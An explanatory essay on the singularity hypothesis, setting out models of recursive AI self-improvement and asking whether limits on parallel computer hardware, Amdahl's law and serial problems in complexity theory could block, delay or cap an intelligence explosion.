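# The singularity hypothesis and whether the limits of computer hardware could delay it

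## The singularity hypothesis and the objection from hardware

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) able to design better AI would start a feedback loop, with each system helping to build a better successor, and that machine intelligence would then grow very fast and far surpass human intelligence. Writers call the loop recursive self-improvement and the rapid growth an intelligence explosion. The singularity is the upheaval that such an explosion would bring to human affairs. Mathematicians use the word more strictly, for a quantity that reaches infinity in finite time. Hutter (2012) distinguishes the two meanings in *Can Intelligence Explode?* and thinks that the laws of physics probably rule out the mathematical kind. An intelligence explosion does not require anything to become infinite, so it remains possible.

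One objection to the singularity hypothesis concerns hardware. For decades, computers became faster because each processor became faster. Computing power now grows mostly because companies run more processors in parallel, which greatly speeds up some tasks but barely speeds up others. If the work of improving AI gains little from extra processors, the cycle of AI improving AI could slow down or stop long before machines became far more intelligent than people.

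### The argument from Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

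Good's founding statement of the singularity hypothesis already relied on assumptions about hardware. Some of Good's contemporaries saw no point in building a machine with merely human intelligence, since ordinary reproduction makes human brains more cheaply. Good answered that for double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent, which assumes that more equipment produces more intelligence. Good also thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once, because the brain works that way. Computers might gain a millionfold advantage over the brain in raw pulse speed, but Good's estimate gave the human cortex about five billion neurons with thousands of connections each. Good was not certain that the machine would need so much parallelism, since one made of reliable parts might manage with far fewer operations than the brain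 performs. Later critics treat this likely requirement for parallel hardware as the obstacle.

The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its name. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will include creating still more intelligent entities, in less and less time. He expected the first greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. He also wrote that if no singularity were coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that engineers could not improve further because they could no longer automate the design of ever more complex chips. Individual processors did nearly stop getting faster in the 2000s, but mainly because of heat, and total computing power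 kept growing.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned these sketches into an argument whose premises a critic can deny one at a time. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. There will be human-level AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is human-level AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, then soon afterwards there will be superintelligence, meaning AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
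4. Therefore there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers, a philosopher, allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step that his argument says will follow "soon afterwards". Every premise also assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster, a ban or a shortage of resources.

Good's reasoning supports the step to superintelligence, but Chalmers found a hidden assumption in it, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without something like it, each machine could design a better one forever and the series might still never reach superintelligence. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence allows a further gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. An endless series of these gains compounds to about 21%.

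The evidence for the thesis is thin. Chalmers gave the example of Alan Turing, supposing that his fairly small lead over an average person in design ability made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, presents longer-term evidence against the thesis. Over more than thirty years, the ratings of chess programs rose linearly, while the computing capacity and the efficiency of the algorithms behind them grew exponentially.

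The chess record looks like a case of diminishing returns, but that depends on how skill is measured. On the Elo scale, which measures chess skill, a player with a 100-point lead beats the opponent 64% of the time. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers recognized the general problem that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure. The chess record therefore does not refute the proportionality thesis, though it does make Good's use of "unquestionably" hard to defend.

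To support the claim that superintelligence would follow "soon", Chalmers suggested a further premise, that the AI systems doing the design work will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. A related idea, the speed explosion, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, depends entirely on hardware. In a speed explosion, AI designs faster processors, then runs on them and designs the next ones sooner. Chalmers treated the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, so a failure of the speed explosion would not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, though it would remove one reason to expect a quick one.

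### Chips, models and algorithms

A chip is a small piece of silicon covered with electronic switches, called transistors, which together carry out arithmetic. By Thorstad's figures, the best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. A processor is a chip, or part of one, that works through a sequence of instructions. An algorithm is the method those instructions follow, and two algorithms can reach the same answer with very different amounts of arithmetic.

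In present-day AI, a model is a huge collection of numbers together with the rules for using them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets these numbers. During training, a program repeatedly feeds data through the model and adjusts the numbers slightly each time so that the outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks it a question.

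Compute is computing power, which researchers count in arithmetic operations or simply in chips. Since a better algorithm does more with the same number of operations, researchers also speak of effective compute:

effective compute = compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and finds a training method that produces an equally good model with half the arithmetic. The company has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips.

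The last distinction is between serial and parallel work. Parallel steps can be done at the same time, while each serial step has to follow the one before it. Marking exam papers is parallel work, so ten teachers can mark a pile in about a tenth of the time one teacher needs. Reading a detective novel is serial because each chapter depends on the earlier ones, so ten readers cannot follow the plot in a tenth of the time by taking a chapter each.

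### The objection from hardware

With these terms in hand, the objection is as follows:

1. Single processors have nearly stopped getting faster.
2. Added compute therefore comes from more processors working in parallel.
3. Many tasks use parallel processors badly, because they contain steps that have to wait for one another.
4. Improving AI is, in large part, a task of this kind.
5. Therefore, as AI systems add compute, each addition will speed up their self-improvement less, and the loop will slow.

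The objection from hardware depends on the claim that improving AI is itself a largely serial task, though people often leave this claim out. The premises about processors are easier to defend. *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, an essay sceptical of fast AI progress, calls parallelization the single most important mechanism behind improvements in AI. This may support the objection, but it also counts against it, because if AI has improved mainly by doing more things at once, at least some of the work that matters must suit parallel hardware very well.

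Optimistic models of the self-improvement loop tend to assume that all of it can be split across processors. Even *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is forum slang for a sudden takeoff in machine intelligence), whose overall conclusion is cautious, makes this assumption. In its growth model, an AI searches for upgrades to its own software, and doubling its hardware doubles the rate at which it finds them. This holds only if the search splits perfectly across processors, which the essay calls reasonable but does not argue for. Anyone who presses the hardware objection will deny it. The essay also warns that speeding up one part of a programmer's work does little if the other parts stay slow, and it is not obvious why an AI's search for upgrades should avoid this problem.

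The answer may also differ between kinds of work. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, a forum post arguing that a takeoff within days is unlikely, says that the graphics processors used for AI are very good at training language models in parallel but much less good at running them. On that view, extra chips help a model learn from what people have already written far more than they help it build up experience of its own. Training, thinking, research and chip manufacture each need to be considered separately.

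### Block, delay or cap

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion that "the loop will slow" is vague, and people on both sides switch between very different readings of it. Suppose AI would become a thousand times more capable in two years with unlimited hardware. Hardware blocks the explosion if, from the start, each round of improvement brings less than the one before, so growth fades out close to where it began. It delays the explosion if the thousandfold gain still comes but takes, say, twenty years. It caps the explosion if growth is fast at first but stops at some level, perhaps ten times the starting point, because chips or electricity run out.

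A low enough cap on growth amounts to a block, but otherwise these outcomes call for different evidence. The years it takes to build a chip factory are a reason to expect delay, but they don't affect where growth would end. Physical limits on computation are a reason to expect a cap, though possibly one so high that it hardly matters. Hutter notes that today's computers are very far from those limits, and that a planet converted into the best possible computer would be a fair approximation to a true singularity. Engineering difficulties might stop the process much earlier. Hutter compares that case to the economic accelerations that followed the inventions of farming and industry, or to something even less spectacular.

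Thorstad's paper shows how easily the readings can be confused. In discussing bottlenecks, Thorstad writes that self-improvement "may be delayed" by one process that is hard to speed up, such as mining materials or building factories. In the summary a few pages later, Thorstad claims that a single bottleneck is enough "to halt an intelligence explosion". This is less careless than it looks, because speed is part of Thorstad's definition. An explosion has to be a sustained period of accelerating growth, and Thorstad suggests that even doubling intelligence every two years, which would bring a thousandfold gain in twenty years, may be too slow to qualify.

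*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) uses a much weaker definition than Thorstad's, under which even a century-long climb to a thousand times the human level would be "an explosion of sorts". A thousandfold gain over twenty years could thus count against the hypothesis by Thorstad's definition and in its favour by Loosemore's, even if the two agreed about what hardware does. Much of the dispute over whether hardware "prevents" an explosion seems to be about what counts as one.

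Loosemore expects a delay. If the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, the world could build perhaps hundreds of such machines in a couple of years, but probably not a million. Few machines would mean few copies of the AI, and so little extra research. As hardware became cheaper, the copies would multiply, some would work on improving hardware, and the explosion would still begin. This argument is sensible, but Loosemore's answers to several other obstacles rely on increasing clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its instructions. For instance, if software turns out to be too complicated for the AI to improve, the AI can move to hardware that runs a thousand times faster. The hardware objection starts from the fact that little more speed can be gained this way.

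Hardware could also first cap the gains from software and then delay further progress. Another participant in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expects better software alone to bring a tenfold to thousandfold improvement over six to twelve months, before progress has to wait for slow and expensive changes in hardware. Gains of that size would matter a great deal even if the hardware objection holds for all later progress.

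### The reply from algorithms

The main reply to the objection is that good algorithms, rather than chips, may be in short supply. Better algorithms get more out of existing chips, so they don't require new ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the hypothesis, asks what happens when intelligence reinvests its work in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms (*New report*, the announcement of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). The hardware objection nearly rules out faster computers and makes additional computing power worth less than it seems, but it does not directly affect better algorithms. Chalmers also held in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck, though he was discussing how to reach human-level AI, and the main obstacle may be different after that. The reply that algorithms can still improve also has a gap, because researchers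 usually have to test a new algorithm to know whether it is any good, and those tests run on chips.

When Good, Vinge and Chalmers wrote, nobody could test these claims, because no machine took part in designing its successors in the way they had in mind. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, including much of the programming. Chalmers had pointed out that the argument can use programming ability instead of a general measure of intelligence, as long as systems better at programming can create systems that are better still. Researchers can now partly measure whether they can, and how much extra compute each further improvement takes.

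## How a feedback loop becomes explosive growth

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over all the research behind the doublings. The first doubling still takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the doubling after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and computing speed reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense.

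This argument, known as the speed explosion, goes back to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), but the series comes from Yudkowsky's 1996 version, which Hutter quotes. Hutter adds that if the argument is valid, Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) predicts its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

Solomonoff's own model relies on more machines rather than faster ones. While only people do the research, the cost of computing halves every four years. A fixed yearly budget then buys artificial computer scientists, who join the human ones, and costs fall at a rate proportional to the size of the combined community. If the yearly budget could buy as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community at starting prices, the community becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. With a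 tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long and never prevents the infinity. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper.

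Both versions assume that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, and that nobody has to wait for factories or experiments. The four-year series also needs AI to do practically all of the research. Yudkowsky's essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* answers a critic who said that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from 2018, then a decade away. He expected Moore's law to change very little, because the engineers would think no faster. Porter (1997) noted early on, in *COMP/MISC*, that the series reaches infinity only if computing speed has no ceiling.

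The hardware objection affects the two versions differently. The four-year series needs processors that keep getting faster, which chipmakers can barely supply any more. Solomonoff's model only needs cheaper processors, but it also requires a thousand AI researchers working in parallel to achieve a thousand times as much as one. Solomonoff thought they would achieve even more, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know without having to talk to each other as human colleagues do.

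### The growth equation

One equation covers the four-year series as well as much weaker loops:

dA/dt = k · A^p

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is its growth rate, and k is a constant. The exponent p measures how strongly current capability feeds into further improvement. When A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^p. Each doubling therefore adds twice as much capability as the one before, at 2^p times the rate, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long.

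If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before (41% longer when p = ½). If p is exactly 1, all doublings take the same time, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, as in the four-year series, where p = 2, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The times then add up to a finite total, so A reaches infinity at a definite date.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that computers do the research, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, then judged this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. To his surprise, the model still produced a mathematical singularity under a much weaker assumption, that the number of computers and the power of each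 one both increase in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. When total computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, growth was merely exponential.

Moravec later solved the equation for exponents between these cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). If capability initially grows at 100% a year, it becomes infinite after one year with an exponent of 2, after ten years with 1.1, and after a hundred years with 1.01. As the exponent falls toward 1, the singularity comes later, but it still occurs unless the exponent reaches 1.

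*Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and also losses from coordinating an ever larger number of computers. Economists already had an equation with a separate term for each effect.

### Adding diminishing returns

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 whose central equation is:

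dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In Jones's work, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find after the easy ones have been found. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

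AI changes this because software can supply the researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the compute on which the AI researchers run. AI labour is then simply effective compute, L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently whenever the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The meaning of r varies between papers. Here it always means λ/β, but the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for p in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

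The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough AI labour for the next doubling of effort. The loop then speeds up without any new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each round of progress yields less labour than the next one requires.

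Take λ = 0.6 and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Whether the loop accelerates then depends on β:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r = λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Exponent p | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 9 months | 18 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6 months | 31 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 90 months | 200 months |

In the first case, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so ten doublings take 90 months instead of the 120 they would take at a steady pace. The equation reaches infinity after about 15 years, much longer than the four-year series takes, even though r is comfortably above the threshold.

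In the second case, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. Efficiency still rises a thousandfold in under 17 years and keeps rising afterwards. An r below 1 therefore means that the loop slows down, and concluding that it stops requires a further assumption. A real technology may well have a ceiling, but Ord notes that diminishing returns of this form can never halt growth by themselves, because the equation does not include one.

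### What the threshold leaves out

Chips enter the equation through C and parallel work through λ. Twice the compute gives twice as many AI researchers, who make progress about 1.5 times as fast if λ = 0.6. If the original researchers worked twice as fast instead, and their experiments kept up, the rate of progress would double. Faster processors therefore speed up the loop more than additional ones do.

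Even the factor of 1.5 may be too high. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that standard growth models keep λ constant however many researchers there are, as if research could be divided without limit. Suppose λ fell from 0.6 to 0.4 as millions of AI researchers joined the field. With β = 0.5, r would drop from 1.2 to 0.8 and the acceleration would end. The piece still concludes that automated research will probably bring a technological explosion, so its objection is mainly an argument for delay.

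*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition, under which growth accelerates if a 1% rise in software efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting every path by which one influences the other. This total effect corresponds to p in the equation above, but it can change as the loop proceeds, so a loop that accelerates this year may not accelerate next year. For example, a shortage of experiment compute could weaken the link between more capable AI and better algorithms.

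Treating all research labour as interchangeable is also a problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the loop, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

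This test is stricter than the single threshold, but it still leaves out much of the hardware problem. The only compute in Tadepalli's model is the inference compute used to run the AI researchers. A company could meet both conditions and still lack the chips to train new models or test new ideas.

The standard model also omits factors that would make an explosion more likely. Ord describes it as a model of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and thinks it may understate what is possible because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds research in other sectors and lets higher economic output pay for more research. In its simulation, fully automated software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. Feedback loops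 that are too weak to produce explosive growth separately can be strong enough together, so an r below 1 for software would not rule it out.

### Improvement in rounds

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, researchers have to develop an improvement and train a model with it before the new model can help them. The time it takes to complete this loop once is the generation time, and Ord shows that it determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible.

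Ord's argument begins with continuous growth. In the equation dA/dt = k · A^p, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time, but only because the equation uses powers of A. If capability instead grows at a rate of A × log A, it becomes an exponential of an exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. Moravec had found this case in 2003, and had also found that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Ord suggests that A × log A growth might arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number rose. He considers it little more than an interesting footnote for continuous growth.

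If improvement comes in rounds of fixed length and each round adds the square of the current capability, a capability of 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five rounds. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity by the end of the first round. Growth in rounds stays finite however large the gains are, because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

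To reach infinity, the loop has to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, so the rounds must shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years. If the rounds instead take 12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

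The only other requirement is that capability should have no upper bound as the rounds continue. Adding the same small amount each time is enough. Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, capability grows far faster than any exponential from round to round, but there is no singularity because the rounds shrink slightly too slowly. In another, the rounds shrink a little faster, and a singularity occurs even though each gain is smaller than the last.

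The four-year series passes this test if each doubling is one round, because the rounds then halve in length. But falling doubling times alone are not enough. Suppose every round takes a year, and the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by 16. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then 3, as it would on the way to a singularity, but the generation time stays at a year, so capability stays finite. The worked example likewise reaches infinity after 15 years only because its rounds become arbitrarily short.

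The importance of a quantity going to infinity also depends on which quantity it is. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, even though its accuracy has only risen to 100%. Unlimited software efficiency would be a much bigger change, but Ord doubts that it would guarantee skill at everything, because current training methods work best on tasks where a program can check the answers.

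### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Once they reach a minimum, the shape of growth depends on how much each generation adds. A fixed amount per generation gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. If the percentage keeps rising, growth can remain faster than exponential indefinitely, but it never reaches infinity.

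Growth can still be extremely fast with a minimum doubling time. If no doubling in the four-year series can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast after four years, instead of infinitely fast, and their speed then rises sixteenfold every year. Ord makes the same point with a loop that runs research at ten times its human pace without changing the shape of the curve, so that each year would bring a decade of progress. His theorem rules out infinite growth in a finite time, which few people in the field literally expected, but it gives little reassurance about growth that is finite and very fast.

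If each round improves AI by a roughly constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

- Phase 0: people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential.
- Phase 2: generation times reach their floor, and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
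- Phase 3: capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Hardware could cause the ceiling in phase 3, for example if even the best possible silicon chips are not good enough for further progress. Hardware delays act earlier, by lengthening the generation time. A round is complete only when the new model has been trained or the new chip has been made, and adding AI researchers does not automatically shorten either wait. Suppose a round consists of one month of research and five months of training. Researchers who work ten times as fast shorten the round from 6 months to 5.1. They may fit more improvements into each round, so progress can still speed up considerably, but they cannot make rounds much more frequent unless they also shorten training.

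Several loops run at once, and their generation times differ enormously. By Ord's estimates, it takes decades to design a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months to design a better way of training a model, and seconds to redesign the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. The quickest loops probably run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same. The slowest need not hold up the others, since software can keep improving on existing chips while engineers work on new ones. A long wait for better chips therefore does not by itself set the pace of an explosion, which is limited by the minimum generation time of whichever loop still has large gains left.

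This makes early measurements hard to interpret. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a mathematical singularity without strong assumptions about what happens later. He wants AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training, because how far and how quickly those times can fall would provide evidence beyond growth rates alone.

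## What parallel processors cannot speed up

Until about 2004, computers became faster mainly because chipmakers raised the clock speed. An old program simply ran faster on a new machine, and nobody had to rewrite it. Heat put an end to this. The power that a chip turns into heat is roughly

power = C × V² × F

where F is the clock speed, V is the voltage, and C (the capacitance) grows with the number of transistors that switch at each step. For decades chipmakers made transistors smaller and lowered the voltage, which offset the heat from faster clocks. By the early 2000s they could not lower the voltage much further without making the transistors slow or leaky, so a faster clock meant a hotter chip. In May 2004 Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, and most accounts treat that decision as the end of the race for clock speed.

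Transistors kept shrinking, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Slowing a core's clock by 20% also allows a 20% lower voltage, so by the power equation the core needs only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the power. Two slow cores therefore use about as much power as one fast core and can do 60% more work, provided that the work splits in two. By 2012 ordinary desktop computers had four cores. AI companies now link many thousands of chips, each with thousands of small arithmetic units.

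### Amdahl's law

A job that takes one processor 100 hours might consist of 5 hours of serial work and 95 hours of parallel work. With 1,000 processors, the parallel work takes less than six minutes, but the serial work still takes 5 hours, so the whole job finishes 19.6 times as fast. A million processors would hardly improve on that, because the job can never take less than 5 hours.

In general, let s be the serial share of a job and N the number of processors. If the job takes one unit of time on one processor, it takes s + (1 − s)/N on N of them, so

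speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As the number of processors N grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s, where s is the share of the work that must be done serially. When s is 5%, the limit is 20. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, notes that Amdahl's successors wrote down the formula, and that it holds for any activity that is only partly parallel, including research. Amdahl warned that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless serial processing improves at nearly the same rate, which it has not done since 2004.

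The formula also overestimates the speed-up, because it assumes that the parallel pieces take equally long, that each processor gets exactly one, and that coordinating them takes no time. In an example of Végh's, three processors share a job that is three-quarters parallel, which should double its speed. When the pieces differ in length and coordination takes time, the speed-up falls to 1.43, as if only 45% of the job were parallel.

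Adding processors can even slow a job down, because they have to coordinate. Suppose that in the 100-hour job every processor adds 3.6 seconds of messages to the total. The best possible speed-up is then about 17.8 times, with roughly 300 processors. With 10,000 processors it drops to 6.7, and with 100,000 the job takes longer than it would on a single processor. Engineers can avoid much of this delay, for instance by having processors pass messages along a branching tree, so that messaging time grows with the logarithm of the number of processors instead of the number itself.

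The serial share is therefore partly a property of the machine. Two early supercomputers, Intel's Delta and Fujitsu's AP 1000, each had 512 processors. On the same standard test, solving large systems of equations, the Delta ran at 3% of its theoretical speed and the AP 1000 at 29%. By Végh's calculation, the Delta behaved as if 6.3% of the job were serial and the AP 1000 as if 0.5% were. Over the following 25 years, the effective serial share of the best machines fell roughly exponentially. Végh nonetheless thought in 2017 that Amdahl's law limited the size of supercomputers, and that reaching a billion billion operations a second would take major further improvements. The American machine Frontier passed that mark in 2022. Engineers can raise a limit calculated from today's serial share if they reduce that share.

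### Larger jobs instead of faster ones

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people usually buy a bigger machine to take on a bigger job, rather than to finish an old one sooner. A weather forecaster who gets 1,000 processors will usually still publish tomorrow's forecast at the same hour, but with much finer detail.

Gustafson's calculation starts with a job's running time on the parallel machine. Suppose 1,000 processors take 100 hours to finish a job, with 5 hours spent on serial work and 95 on parallel work. A single processor would need 5 hours for the serial work and 95,000 for the rest, so the parallel machine is about 950 times as fast. In general, this scaled speed-up is s + (1 − s) × N, where s is the serial fraction of the parallel machine's running time and N is the number of processors.

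The table compares the three calculations for a serial share of 5%. The middle column includes the 3.6 seconds of messages per processor.

| Processors | Fixed job (Amdahl) | Fixed job with message costs | Job that grows with the machine (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 16.5 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 16.4 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 | 95,000 |

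The two laws give different speedups because they measure the 5% differently. Gustafson measures it as a share of the running time on the parallel machine. On a single processor, the serial part of his job would take 5 of 95,005 hours, or 0.005%, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives a speedup of 950. Gustafson's reply works whenever the parallel part of a job can grow while the serial part stays the same size.

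Both laws apply to AI that improves AI, because each round of improvement produces some gain and takes some time. With more chips, a company can train a larger model or test more ideas in the same month, which increases the gain from the round. To shorten the round, the company has to finish a fixed job sooner, and Amdahl's law limits how much extra chips can help with that. Parallel hardware is therefore much better at supporting large gains per round than ever shorter rounds. This is a reason to expect a minimum time per round, and so a delay, but only a weak reason to expect self-improvement to fail.

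### Problems that seem to be serial

In Amdahl's law, the serial share of a job is fixed. Whether a cleverer method could reduce that share is a question in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require as they grow.

Multiplying 1,024 numbers together takes 1,023 steps if a program does one multiplication at a time. A parallel program can multiply all the numbers in pairs at once, leaving 512, then pair those up, and finish in 10 rounds. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) uses this kind of multiplication to introduce the class NC, which contains the problems that parallel processors can solve extremely quickly. The time must grow no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, and the number of processors no faster than some fixed power of the size itself. For an input of a million items,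 the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, so a method whose time grows as the square of the logarithm needs about 400 steps.

The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor can do the work of many processors one after another. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC.

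P-complete problems are the best candidates for problems outside NC. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and fast parallel programs can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would therefore yield one for everything in P. The standard example is working out the output of a circuit of simple logic gates, where no gate can produce its result until the gates feeding it have produced theirs. In a long chain of gates, there is no obvious way to find the last result without computing all the others first.

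Most complexity theorists believe that P-complete problems are inherently serial. They have studied a great many of these problems without finding a fast parallel method for any, and such a method would let every efficient computation run in very few parallel steps. But nobody has proved that these problems are serial, and a proof would have to rule out every possible fast parallel method. The same difficulty surrounds the more famous question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) that the question is still open and that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

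No result from 2026 appears to have settled P versus NC either, although one concerned a related problem called bipartite matching, which is to pair everyone in one group with a willing partner from another. Textbook methods improve the pairing one step at a time, and each step depends on all the earlier choices. But researchers have known since 1979 that a parallel computer can use random numbers to test whether a full pairing exists. The program puts a random number in a table wherever two people are willing to pair and a zero everywhere else, then computes the table's determinant, a single number that parallel machines can calculate quickly. If the determinant is not zero, a full pairing exists. If it is zero, there is almost certainly none.

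Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that whether a parallel method for bipartite matching could work without randomness had been an open question since the 1980s. In June 2026 five researchers showed that it could. Kopparty and Saraf (2026), in *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC*, call the five researchers' method the first of its kind and note that it finds the pairing as well as detecting whether one exists. The best-known methods for matching were serial, but the problem itself can be solved in parallel. Matching was never known to be P-complete, and the randomized method had already suggested that it was parallel, so the result provides little evidence about P versus NC. When a reader asked Limaye and Husfeldt whether anything about NC mattered for graphics processors or machine learning, they replied that they knew of no such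 link.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 did not settle P versus NC. None of the 40 groups of results that the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists under theoretical computer science is about that question. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) highlights a proof that random numbers add no power to programs with very little memory, but theorists already knew how to run such programs quickly in parallel.

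Even a proof that P-complete problems lie outside NC would support the hardware objection much less than it seems to. NC is defined so strictly that a problem can fall outside it and still run much faster on parallel hardware. If a method needs a million steps on one processor and a thousand on many, and the parallel time keeps growing as the square root of the serial time, the problem falls well outside NC, but the parallel machine is still a thousand times as fast.

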